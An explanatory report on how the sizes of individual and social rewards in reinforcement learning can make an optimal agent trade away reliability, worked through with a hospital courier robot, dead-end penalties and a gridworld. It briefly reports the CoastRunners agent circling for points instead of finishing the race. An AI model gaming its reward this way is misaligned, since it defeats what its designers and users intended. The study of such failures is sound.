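# How the size of individual and social rewards can give an agent perverse incentives

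## What does it mean to give an agent both its own goal and a social goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the behaviour that brings the highest total reward. The designer uses these rewards to specify what the agent should do. Often the designer wants the agent to finish a task of its own and also to help the people around it, or at least stay out of their way. A common approach is to write one reward for the task and another for the agent's effect on others, then add the two together.

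To add an agent's own reward to a social reward, the designer has to choose a size for each. If finishing a task earns ten and doing a bystander a favour earns four, for example, those numbers determine how much of one the agent will give up for more of the other. A perverse incentive is a reward that makes it optimal for the agent to behave in a way the designer would reject. Badly chosen sizes can create one even if the designer has ranked every possible outcome correctly and the training has worked perfectly.

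### Agents, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. In this simple case, the robot's state at each step is its battery charge, high or low. Its possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. For example, searching on a low battery may leave the battery low or drain it completely, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

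Even in this toy example, the rewards set how many cans a rescue is worth. With a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue, one rescue is exactly as bad for the robot as losing three cans. A designer who minded rescues more could change the −3 to −10, and the same learning method might then produce a more cautious robot.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, sometimes with an element of chance ("on a low battery, recharge nine times out of ten"). The return is the total reward over a whole run. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so the aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Learning methods usually only get near it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)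 describes the result as an approximately optimal policy, which the agent finds by interacting with its environment and without a full model of it. A trained agent can therefore behave badly because it has learned badly. With perverse incentives, however, the bad behaviour is itself optimal, so better learning makes the problem worse.

Many designers also discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts about 35% as much. Discounting keeps totals finite in runs that never end and gives the agent a reason to hurry. It also changes the relative weight of two objectives if the agent achieves one sooner than the other. The courier example below has short runs with a definite end, so it doesn't need discounting (γ = 1), and each reward keeps the size the designer gave it.

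### Adding the two rewards

The reward in this model is always a single number. Sutton and Barto justify this with their "reward hypothesis", which says that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences fit the hypothesis and addresses the concern about goals with several parts. Its example is a driverless taxi between an airport and a university that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. To guide the taxi with one number, someone must decide how much punctuality a given amount of safety is worth.

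For an agent with its own objective and a social one, the simplest such number is a weighted sum:

R = a·R_own + b·R_social

R is the reward the agent receives at a step. R_own is the part that depends on the agent's own objective, the task its designer assigned. R_social is the part that depends on how other people or agents fare. The weights a and b are fixed positive numbers that multiply R_own and R_social before the two are added. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) train agents on rewards of this kind and call the weights "caring coefficients".

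The designer has to decide how to define R_social. The agent usually does not know what the others want, so Alamdari and colleagues give it a set of guesses about their rewards, with a probability for each, and use the average. They also try using the most pessimistic guess instead of the average, and a version in which only the worst-off person counts. In another version, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off, so it has a reason to avoid harm but none to do favours. A later paper by the same group, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), describes a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, which should clean up and not finish the milk, because other students may need it. Whether the robot should also buy milk depends on which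 version of R_social the designer chose, even before the weights are considered.

Only the ratio of the weights a and b affects which policy is best, because doubling both doubles every return. One unit of R_social is worth b/a units of R_own to the agent. Setting both weights to 1 makes the agent impartial only if the two rewards are in comparable units. If R_own is 1 for a finished task and R_social counts the minutes that other people save, an agent with equal weights values saving someone one minute as much as finishing a task.

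The agent's expected return is a times the expected return on its own objective plus b times the expected return on the social one, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Nothing in this expression sets a minimum for the return on the agent's own objective, and a large enough gain in the social return can always make up for a loss in it.

### The hospital courier

Suppose a hospital has a courier robot. The pharmacy loads it with a parcel for one ward, and delivering that parcel is the robot's own objective. A second ward also has a parcel waiting, which the robot may carry, and delivering it is the social objective. The robot can go straight to the first ward or make a detour. Lifts break down, corridors fill with beds and the battery is finite, so no route is certain to succeed. R_own is 1 at the step when the first parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, and R_social is defined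 the same way for the second parcel.

A run can end in four ways, which the designer ranks from best to worst: the robot delivers both parcels, only its own, only the other ward's, or neither. The robot's own parcel ranks above the other ward's because its ward is relying on this robot, while the other ward has a porter who comes round later anyway. In the report, a goal state is an end state in which the robot has achieved at least one objective, so the first three outcomes are goal states.

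This list is a preference ordering. It ranks outcomes and leaves open how much better one is than the next. A reward function cannot leave that open, because it consists of numbers, and many different sets of numbers fit the same list:

| End state | Designer's rank | Return | With a = 10, b = 1 | With a = 10, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both delivered | 1 | a + b | 11 | 19 |
| Own only | 2 | a | 10 | 10 |
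| Other only | 3 | b | 1 | 9 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any weights with a > b > 0 reproduce the designer's ranking. But if a is 10, the robot's own parcel is worth ten of the other ward's when b is 1, and only slightly more than one when b is 9.

The robot chooses a policy, which leads to each end state with some probability. If it could choose the end state directly, the gap would make no difference, because it would choose "both delivered" under either set of weights. One policy might lead to both deliveries in 60 runs out of 100, only its own in 25, only the other in 5 and neither in 10. Its reliability, meaning the probability that it achieves the robot's own objective, is then 85%. In Bowling and colleagues' definitions, the environment and the policy together produce a probability distribution over histories, and a preference between two policies is a preference between their distributions.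 The courier's designer has ranked the four outcomes but has not yet ranked probability distributions over them.

The gap affects whether a reward counts as misspecified. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. Both columns of numbers in the table preserve that ordering over the four end states, but at least one may fail to preserve it over policies, because the two can rank gambles differently.

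### When the trade counts as perverse

The hospital may want its courier robot to accept somewhat lower reliability in order to help a second ward. The trade-off counts as perverse if the stakeholders would reject it when fully informed. The stakeholders are the two wards, their patients and the hospital that runs the robot. They are fully informed if they know which policies were open to the robot, how likely each end state was under each policy, and what was in the parcels.

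So the test applies to the policy rather than to a single run. A robot may follow a policy that everybody would endorse and still deliver only the other ward's parcel because a lift was broken.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several views of what an AI system should follow. Literal instructions fail quickly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent whose training rewarded a high score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Actual choices are a poor guide too, since people sometimes choose what harms them or choose without knowing the facts. An alternative is to follow what a person would want the agent to do if she were rational and informed, as the position paper *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) puts it. Nobody can observe that person, so any verdict about what she would want involves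 some guesswork.

The harder problem is that there are several stakeholders. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether only the user's goals and well-being should count or other people's as well. If only the first ward counts, nearly any detour that makes the courier less reliable looks perverse, but some detours are clearly worthwhile if the second ward counts too. The test gives a firm answer when informed stakeholders agree, as they sometimes will. Staff waiting for printer paper, for example, would hardly want the robot to put a blood delivery at risk for it. When stakeholders disagree, the test needs a rule for combining their views, and choosing that rule is a separate problem.

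There is evidence that people make such trades deliberately. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to play a manager who assigns projects either to an AI system or to a human worker. The participants saw how accurate each was likely to be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with other work. In the first experiment, with 200 of the participants, it took on average 3.46 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. In the second, with the other 600, the amount needed rose with the importance of the project, from 2.96 points at low stakes to 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes.

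The participants were online volunteers imagining a job, and the customers who would have received the less accurate work had no say, so these numbers should not be used to set a hospital robot's rewards. The results do show that accepting a lower chance of success for someone else's benefit can be a considered choice, and that the rate at which people make this trade depends on what is at stake. The courier's b/a, however, is fixed. A ratio that everyone would accept for a parcel of bandages may be perverse for a parcel of blood, unless the designer makes the rewards depend on the contents.

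An exchange rate can also be too high or too low. When Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, 17 put more weight on enjoyment than people did at low stakes, and 19 put more weight on accuracy than people did at high stakes. A courier that refuses a trivial detour both wards would have welcomed also has a bad weight, though its mistake is less likely to appear in an incident report.

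### A wrong weight and a missing objective

A courier robot that gives up its own parcel too readily and one that knocks over a drip stand on its way both have faulty rewards, but the faults differ. The first robot's reward includes both objectives but weights them wrongly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting, meaning that the reward in use and the true reward cover the same objectives but differ on their relative importance. Their example is a traffic controller that should keep both commuting times and acceleration low, the latter to limit carbon emissions, but whose reward penalises acceleration too little.

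The second robot's reward, however, does not include the drip stand at all. Amodei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

Leaving an objective out of the reward is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero. An agent with too small a weight on drip stands will still slow down to protect them if the expected damage is large enough, but an agent with no weight on them will never slow down for that reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world of limited resources in which a person values several things and the agent's reward covers only some of them. It identifies the conditions under which optimising such an incomplete reward indefinitely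 drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

Pan and colleagues tested both sorts of fault, among others, in four simulated environments. Of the four rewards with wrong weights, one (too small a penalty for changing lanes) led to a policy that their table marks as misaligned, meaning that the true reward dropped. Of the four that measured the wrong things or left something out, three led to misaligned policies. In one of those three, an agent set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, with a reward that covered health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger model learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low but meant strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection. Four cases of each sort, in different simulators, are too few to conclude that wrong weights are the milder fault.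 The count also slightly understates the harm from wrong weights, because the table lists the Atari game Riverraid as harmless, although longer training there on a reward that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward.

Even a small reward can do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent that should reach a final goal by way of an intermediate one. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state that gives little reward. If the designer also attaches a small reward to the intermediate goal, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there, which is more than it would average by going on. The mistake here is rewarding something that has value only as a means, whereas the second ward's parcel has value in itself. But in both cases, whether a side reward distracts the agent depends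 on how often and how reliably the agent can collect it, as well as on its size.

The natural way to fix a missing objective is to add a term for it to the reward, and every added term needs a weight. If the designer left out the second ward, the robot would have no reason to make a detour. Once the reward includes the second ward with weight b, the robot will make a detour that lowers its chance of delivering its own parcel whenever b is large enough for the detour to raise its expected total reward.

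## How can the size of a reward make an agent less reliable?

Suppose the hospital courier has only two plans. Under plan A, it goes straight to its own ward, delivers its own parcel with probability 0.95 and does not deliver the other ward's parcel. Under plan B, it carries both parcels on a long loop through an old wing, where a single breakdown ends the run, so it delivers both with probability 0.60 and neither with probability 0.40. The designer has set the reward for the robot's own parcel at 10 and must choose a reward s for the other one.

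Plan A has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, whatever s is. Plan B has an expected return of 0.60 × (10 + s), or 6 + 0.6s. The two are equal when s is about 5.83. At s = 5, plan B's expected return is 9.0, so the robot chooses plan A. At s = 6, it is 9.6, so the robot chooses plan B. Raising the reward for the other ward's parcel from 5 to 6 therefore cuts the robot's reliability from 95% to 60%, even though both rewards fit the designer's ranking of the four end states.

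The best available return rises from 9.5 at s = 5 to 9.6 at s = 6, so a designer who watched only the return would see a slight improvement, even though the first ward went from missing one parcel in twenty to missing eight in twenty.

Plan B delivers 1.2 parcels per run on average, against 0.95 for plan A, so a hospital that cared equally about every parcel would reasonably choose it. But the other ward can fall back on its porter. If both wards knew all this and still preferred plan A, a reward of 6 would create a perverse incentive.

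### The exchange rate

The same calculation works for any pair of policies. Let g be the reward for the agent's own objective and s the reward for the social objective. These are the weights a and b of the weighted sum, since each delivery counts as 1. If a policy achieves the agent's own objective with probability p and the social objective with probability q, its expected return is gp + sq. This formula also holds for plan B, where the two parcels arrive or fail together, because it uses only the separate probability of each delivery.

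Now take a more reliable policy A and a less reliable policy B that does more for others. Policy B has the higher expected return when s(q_B − q_A) is greater than g(p_A − p_B), which is the same as

s/g > (p_A − p_B) / (q_B − q_A)

The less reliable policy has the higher expected reward when the ratio of the social reward to the individual reward exceeds the loss in own-goal probability divided by the gain in social-goal probability. For the courier, this threshold is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, so with an individual reward of g = 10, the less reliable policy has the higher expected reward once the social reward exceeds 5.83.

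The designer sets the left-hand side of this inequality, but the right-hand side depends on the building. Suppose the hospital renovates the old wing and plan B's chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The ratio falls to 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, and the robot now switches to plan B at s = 1.88. A robot with s = 5, which used to choose plan A, will choose plan B after the renovation, even though its reward hasn't changed. Its reliability will fall from 95% to 80%, and the first ward will get worse service.

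The inequality also limits the damage, because the probability of achieving the social goal can rise by at most 1. The agent therefore never lowers its own chance of success by more than s/g, which is ten percentage points when g = 10 and s = 1. This limit holds only if the agent can earn the social reward just once. If the robot could count on doing twenty small favours in a run, at 1 each, it would earn 20 from them, so it could abandon its own parcel, worth 10, and still come out ahead.

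Raising s never makes an optimal agent more reliable. To see why, suppose policy 1 is optimal at some social reward s₁, and policy 2 is optimal at a larger reward s₂. Each must do at least as well as the other under its own reward:

gp₁ + s₁q₁ ≥ gp₂ + s₁q₂

gp₂ + s₂q₂ ≥ gp₁ + s₂q₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (s₂ − s₁)(q₂ − q₁) ≥ 0, so policy 2 does at least as much for others as policy 1. Policy 1 can therefore have been optimal at s₁ only if it was at least as reliable as policy 2. The courier's reliability drops all at once because it has only two plans, but an agent with many intermediate plans may lose reliability in small steps.

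Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides effort among several tasks and earns a separate rate for measured results on each. If the employee cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, and an hour's work produces the same measured result on every task, the employee will work only on the task with the highest rate. An employer who wants all the tasks done must therefore pay the same rate for each. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a higher rate for that one draws effort away from the other. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. The best rate for the measured task is then lower than if it were the only task, and sometimes zero, which leaves a fixed wage.

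An employee is limited by effort and the courier by lifts, corridors and a battery, but the same conclusion applies to both. Choosing the right size for one reward requires knowing what the agent would give up to earn it.

### Putting a price on failure

An obvious response is to penalise the robot for failing to deliver its own parcel. If it loses D whenever it fails, its expected return becomes gp − D(1 − p) + sq, which equals (g + D)p + sq − D. The final −D is the same for every policy, so the penalty has the same effect as raising the reward for the robot's own parcel from g to g + D. At s = 6, a penalty of 0.29 is enough to bring the courier back to plan A, but at s = 9 it must be at least 5.43.

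Researchers in automated planning have studied such penalties in detail, though they usually work with costs rather than rewards. Each action has a cost, and the agent looks for the way to reach a goal with the lowest total cost. The courier's cost could be the number of minutes it delays other people in lifts and corridors, so that keeping the cost low is the social objective.

The standard model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) drop this assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot on wheels. An agent in a dead end may keep incurring costs forever. If every policy has some chance of ending there, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the agent can't choose between policies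 by comparing their expected costs.

One of their solutions is to put a finite price D on failure. They illustrate it with someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day of the concert. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveller may miss a connection and therefore the concert. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, a rational traveller takes the airline.

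To see how the choice depends on D, suppose the concert ticket cost 1,000, the jet costs 10,000 and arrives in time 99% of the time, and the airline costs 400 and arrives in time 70% of the time. On average, the airline then costs 400 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 700, and the jet 10,010. The traveller therefore chooses the airline, despite the 30% chance of missing the concert, and would choose the jet only if missing it were as bad as losing at least about 33,100.

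Kolobov and colleagues also let the agent give up. When the expected cost of reaching the goal is at least D, the agent stops and incurs the penalty D. If the airline ticket cost 800 rather than 400, the expected cost of trying would be 1,100, so the traveller would stay at home and lose the 1,000. The chance of reaching the concert would fall from 70% to zero.

They add this rule because, without it, a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may cost more than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, slightly more than the dead end's cost of D. Such a state is possible for every finite D. With the rule, no state costs more than D, but D is now also the highest expected cost the agent will accept to reach its goal.

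A small change in D can make the agent much less reliable. In another of their examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a second costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With D = 4, the risky action costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as the safe one, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action even though it is twice as likely to reach the goal. If D is slightly lower, the agent takes the risky action, and if D is slightly higher, it takes the safe one.

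For some goals, no finite penalty for a dead end seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end is a climber's death. If the penalty D is infinite, every route has an infinite expected cost, so they have the agent maximise the probability of reaching the goal and compare costs only among the policies that achieve this maximum. This strict priority has its own difficulties.

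They also prove that every problem has a finite threshold above which the penalty leads to exactly the same optimal policies as an infinite one. They know of no principled way to find this threshold in advance, but report that a good value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. In their experiments on 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, a penalty of D = 500 was always enough. The version with a finite penalty was also at least ten times faster to solve.

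### A penalty that works in one building and fails in another

Kolobov and colleagues chose a penalty of 500 after looking at each problem. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) shows that a designer cannot choose a penalty once and use it for every problem.

Their Theorem 2 shows that if one policy is more likely to reach the goal than another, there is some D₀ such that the more reliable policy has the lower expected cost for every penalty above D₀. If both policies always succeed, the same holds for the one that reaches the goal at a lower expected cost. When the policies differ in reliability, the proof gives a sufficient size for the penalty, which is the expected cost of the more reliable policy's successful runs divided by the difference between the two probabilities of success.

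However, for any fixed D, there is an environment in which a less reliable policy has the lower expected cost (Theorem 3). The proof uses two actions. One reaches the goal with certainty at a cost of c₁. The other costs c₂ and reaches the goal with probability P, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Freire and Delgado set c₁ above D and c₂ below P × D. An agent that can give up would do so, at a cost of D, rather than take the certain action. But the risky action has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − P)D, which is less than D, so the agent takes it.

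The construction also works with less extreme numbers. Suppose the courier robot can take a safe route, which always succeeds but takes up 12 minutes of other people's time, or a risky route, which takes up only 2 minutes but fails 5% of the time. If the penalty for failure is D, the robot takes the risky route when 2 + 0.05D is less than 12, which means any penalty below 200. (Freire and Delgado's sufficient size is 12/0.05 = 240, somewhat more than necessary.) A careful designer sets D to 210, and the robot takes the safe route. In the next hospital, the corridor is longer and the safe route takes up 13 minutes. The total for the risky route is still only 2 + 0.05 × 210 = 12.5, so the robot takes the risky route.

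In general, the risky action scores higher when the time it saves, divided by D, is greater than the increase in the risk of failure. This is the courier's exchange rate with D in place of g. Saving ten minutes is worth an added 5% risk of failure only if D is below 200, and an added 0.5% risk only if D is below 2,000.

Theorem 3 rules out a penalty that works in every environment, but a designer who can put an upper limit on the time a route could save in one hospital can still choose a penalty that works well enough there. If no route can save more than C minutes compared with the safest one, an optimal agent gives up at most C/D of its probability of success. With C = 10 and D = 10,000, the loss is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

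Discounting has much the same effect. If an agent stuck in a dead end receives a penalty of 1 at every step forever, its total penalty without discounting is infinite. With a discount factor γ, the total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. A designer who picks γ to make learning easier therefore also sets the size of the penalty for failure, perhaps without noticing.

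Theorem 4 is the counterpart of Theorem 2: for a given pair of policies, the agent prefers the more reliable one once γ is close enough to 1. When the policies differ in reliability, this result also requires a reward for reaching the goal, and in the proof the size of that reward depends on γ. Theorem 5 is the counterpart of Theorem 3, so for any fixed γ there is an environment in which the less reliable policy has the lower expected cost. For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent can choose between an action that always succeeds and costs 6, and a risky action that costs 1 and succeeds 95% of the time. If a failure leaves the agent stuck with a cost of 1 per step for ever, the risky action has an expected discounted cost of 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. This is 0.05 less than the cost of the safe action, so the agent accepts a 5% chance of being stuck.

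Freire and Delgado tested both methods on a simulated river that an agent can cross by swimming or by a distant bridge. The current may carry a swimmer over a waterfall, which is a dead end. The bridge is completely safe, but the journey that way takes 201 steps. They varied the penalty from 1 to 10,000 and the discount factor from 0.75 to just below 1, and found both hard to set, because a high chance of success required a high penalty or a discount factor very close to 1. The bridge was optimal only in the strongest of three currents. In the two weaker currents, agents could swim and still reach the other side almost every time, so a policy may be reasonable even if it isn't as reliable as possible.

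Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that the size of a finite penalty has no clear relationship to the resulting policy's failure probability, and limits that probability instead. Freire and Delgado instead propose a utility model that ranks any run that reaches the goal above any run that doesn't.

### When every step has a price

The examples so far have only two options each, with probabilities chosen to make a point. The same effect appears in a standard teaching example, a small grid where the agent makes many decisions. Russell and Norvig describe it in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence.

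The grid has four columns and three rows. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, at (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second the row. A run ends when the agent reaches the top right corner, (4,3), which gives a reward of +1, or the square below it, (4,2), which gives −1. A wall blocks the square at (2,2). Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives the same reward r, which is −0.04 in the standard version.

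Two five-move routes lead from the start to the +1 square. One goes up the left-hand side and along the top. The other goes along the bottom and up through (3,2), beside the −1 square, where a slip to the right ends the run with a reward of −1. If r is negative, each step reduces the agent's total reward, so the agent has a reason to hurry. In a hospital, r might stand for the inconvenience that each step of the robot's journey causes to others.

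The following table varies only r. Each percentage is the probability that an optimal agent reaches the +1 square from the start, calculated by solving the grid exactly.

| Reward per step (r) | What changes as steps become more costly | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0274 to 0 | At (3,2), the agent pushes against the wall so that it can't slip into −1 | 100% |
| −0.0850 to −0.0274 | At (3,2), it heads straight up and risks a slip | 98.6% |
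| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | If it slips to (2,1), it goes on by the riskier route | 97.3% |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | At (4,1), it walks into −1 on purpose | 96.4% |
| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | It chooses the riskier route from the start | 81.1% |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | At (3,1), it makes for the −1 square | 20.6% |
| below −1.6497 | At (3,2), it steps into −1 on purpose | 11.0% |

Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions* gives four of the ranges and leaves the full list as an exercise. The exact solution matches two of the chapter's thresholds, −0.0221 and −0.0850, but gives −0.4526 and −1.6497 where the chapter has −0.4278 and −1.6284. Both give a total of ten optimal policies. At the thresholds −0.0221 and −0.0448, the policy changes only on squares that the agent never reaches from the start, so its reliability stays the same. If r is positive, the agent avoids both exits and collects rewards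 for ever, so its reliability is zero.

The standard step reward of −0.04 is very close to one of these thresholds. At (3,1), an agent can turn back and take the long way round or take the shortcut up past the −1 square. Hahsler, in *MDP*, calculates an expected return of 0.651 for turning back and 0.633 for the shortcut. At −0.045, the shortcut is better. As long as each step carries a penalty, a smaller penalty makes the agent more cautious, as Gao (2021) also points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*.

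Each threshold is the value of r at which two policies have the same expected return. The expected return of a fixed policy is its probability of reaching +1, minus its probability of reaching −1, plus r times its expected number of steps. At r = −1.5643, the agent switches from a policy that takes 5.91 steps on average to one that takes 5.13. Saving 0.77 of a step raises its expected return by about 1.21. The switch also lowers its reliability by 60.5 percentage points, and since each extra failure replaces +1 with −1, this reduces its expected return by twice 0.605, which is also 1.21. Just below this value of r, the agent gives up three-quarters of its successes to save less than one step.

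Adding up effects on several people could easily produce a step reward r of −1.6, even though a designer who compared that number with the +1 would be unlikely to choose it. Suppose each step delays one person and the designer counts that delay as −0.16. The agent then reaches its goal 97.3% of the time. If the same agent works in a corridor where each step delays ten people, and the designer adds up the penalties for their delays, r becomes −1.6 and the agent reaches its goal 20.6% of the time.

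## Why is a correct ranking of goal states not enough?

When the reward s for the other ward's parcel rises from 5 to 6, the hospital courier switches from the reliable plan A to the risky plan B. The ranking of the four end states stays the same, so it can't explain the switch.

The robot can even choose what looks like the lower-ranked option. Suppose the hospital closes the old wing, which rules out plan B, but a short, safe corridor leads to the second ward. Under a new plan C, the robot leaves its own parcel behind and uses its run to deliver the second ward's parcel, which always succeeds. Plan C has a return of s, while plan A still has an expected return of 9.5. If s is between 9.5 and 10, the robot chooses plan C, and its reliability in delivering its own parcel falls from 95% to zero, although "own only" ranks above "other only".

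| | s = 5 | s = 6 | s = 9.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delivered | 15 | 16 | 19.7 |
| Own only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other only | 5 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A (95% own only, 5% neither) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan B (60% both, 40% neither) | 9.0 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Plan C (other only, for certain) | 5 | 6 | 9.7 |

The four end states are in the same order in every column, but the three plans are in a different order in each. A ranking is enough to choose between outcomes that are certain. If the robot could be sure of delivering either parcel but not both, it would deliver its own at any s below 10. But Plan A has a 5% chance of the worst outcome, and the ranking doesn't determine how much weight to give that chance.

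Making s smaller doesn't remove the problem, because for any s above zero, the robot will prefer to be sure of delivering the other parcel if its chance of delivering its own is low enough. The hospital would probably agree with the robot if that chance were 1%, and disagree if it were 95%. The designer has to decide at what chance between 1% and 95% the robot should switch.

### What goals and rankings settle

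A list of goals tells us even less about preferences than a ranking does. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) asked what it means, in terms of preferences, for a planning program to have a goal. They defined a goal as a condition that people prefer to its opposite, other things being equal. The qualification is needed because achieving a goal doesn't make an outcome better than every outcome in which the goal isn't achieved. A hungry monkey may get its bananas late, or slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without.

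By this definition, the courier has two goals, delivering its own parcel and delivering the other one, because each delivery improves the result whether or not the other happens. Together, the goals rank "both" highest and "neither" lowest, but they don't rank "own only" against "other only", because each outcome achieves one goal and misses the other. Goals alone give only a partial order, so Wellman and Doyle conclude that they can determine a unique rational choice only if we also specify how strong the competing preferences are. They also note that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, since it may affect other things the agent cares about. Plan B, for example, raises the chance of the second delivery from zero to 60% but lowers the chance of the first.

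The designer's ranking adds that "own only" beats "other only". This is also enough to decide between some plans with uncertain outcomes. One plan stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each rank or better, and its expected return is then at least as high under any rewards that fit the ranking. For example, a version of plan A that succeeds 97% of the time dominates one that succeeds 95% of the time. But plan B is more likely than plan A to deliver both parcels (60% against 0%) and less likely to deliver at least the robot's own (60% against 95%). Neither plan dominates the other, so the choice depends on the size of the rewards.

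### Indifference points

A ranking is an ordinal preference, so any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. A cardinal preference also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get cardinal preferences from a person's choices between gambles.

Their theorem has four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C. Continuity concerns a good, a middling and a bad outcome. It requires some probability p at which the person is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble that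 gives the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. As Bowling and colleagues state the theorem, these numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so we can choose only where to put zero and what unit to use, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

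The probability p in the continuity axiom is the indifference point. If G stands for the return of each outcome, then at the indifference point

G_mid = p·G_good + (1 − p)·G_bad

and solving for p gives

p = (G_mid − G_bad) / (G_good − G_bad)

For the courier, the good outcome is "own only", the middling one is "other only" and the bad one is "neither". The indifference point is then s/10, which is 50% at s = 5, 60% at s = 6 and 97% at s = 9.7. At s = 9.7, if the robot's chance of delivering its own parcel is below 97%, it prefers a plan that is certain to deliver only the other parcel. Plan A gives it a 95% chance, so it prefers plan C.

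The hospital can check a number like this without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. It only has to decide how low the chance of delivering the robot's own parcel would have to be before the hospital would prefer a guaranteed delivery of the other parcel. If the answer is 20%, then s should be 2, and both s = 5 and s = 6 are too high.

A second question can show whether a weighted sum is the right kind of reward. Suppose the choice is between "own only" for certain and a gamble between "both" and "neither". With s = 2, the indifference point is a 10/12 chance of "both", or about 83%. If the hospital would want a 95% chance before taking the gamble, no value of s fits both answers. The two answers can still be consistent with each other. If the robot fails its own ward, the porter has to fetch that parcel too, so it helps to have the other one already delivered. If the robot has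 delivered its own parcel, the porter can easily manage the other. The other parcel is then worth 2 on its own but only about 0.5 on top of the robot's own. A reward could reflect this, but a weighted sum gives the other parcel the same value in both cases. Wellman and Doyle similarly criticized planning programs that added a constant amount of utility for each goal. This fits their definition of a goal, but it assumes regularities that people stating a goal don't ordinarily intend.

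### Nine rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used both rankings and indifference points to test published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and studied 10 in depth, usually by writing to the researchers. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

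For each reward, they estimated the return in three cases: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten papers, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the other one.

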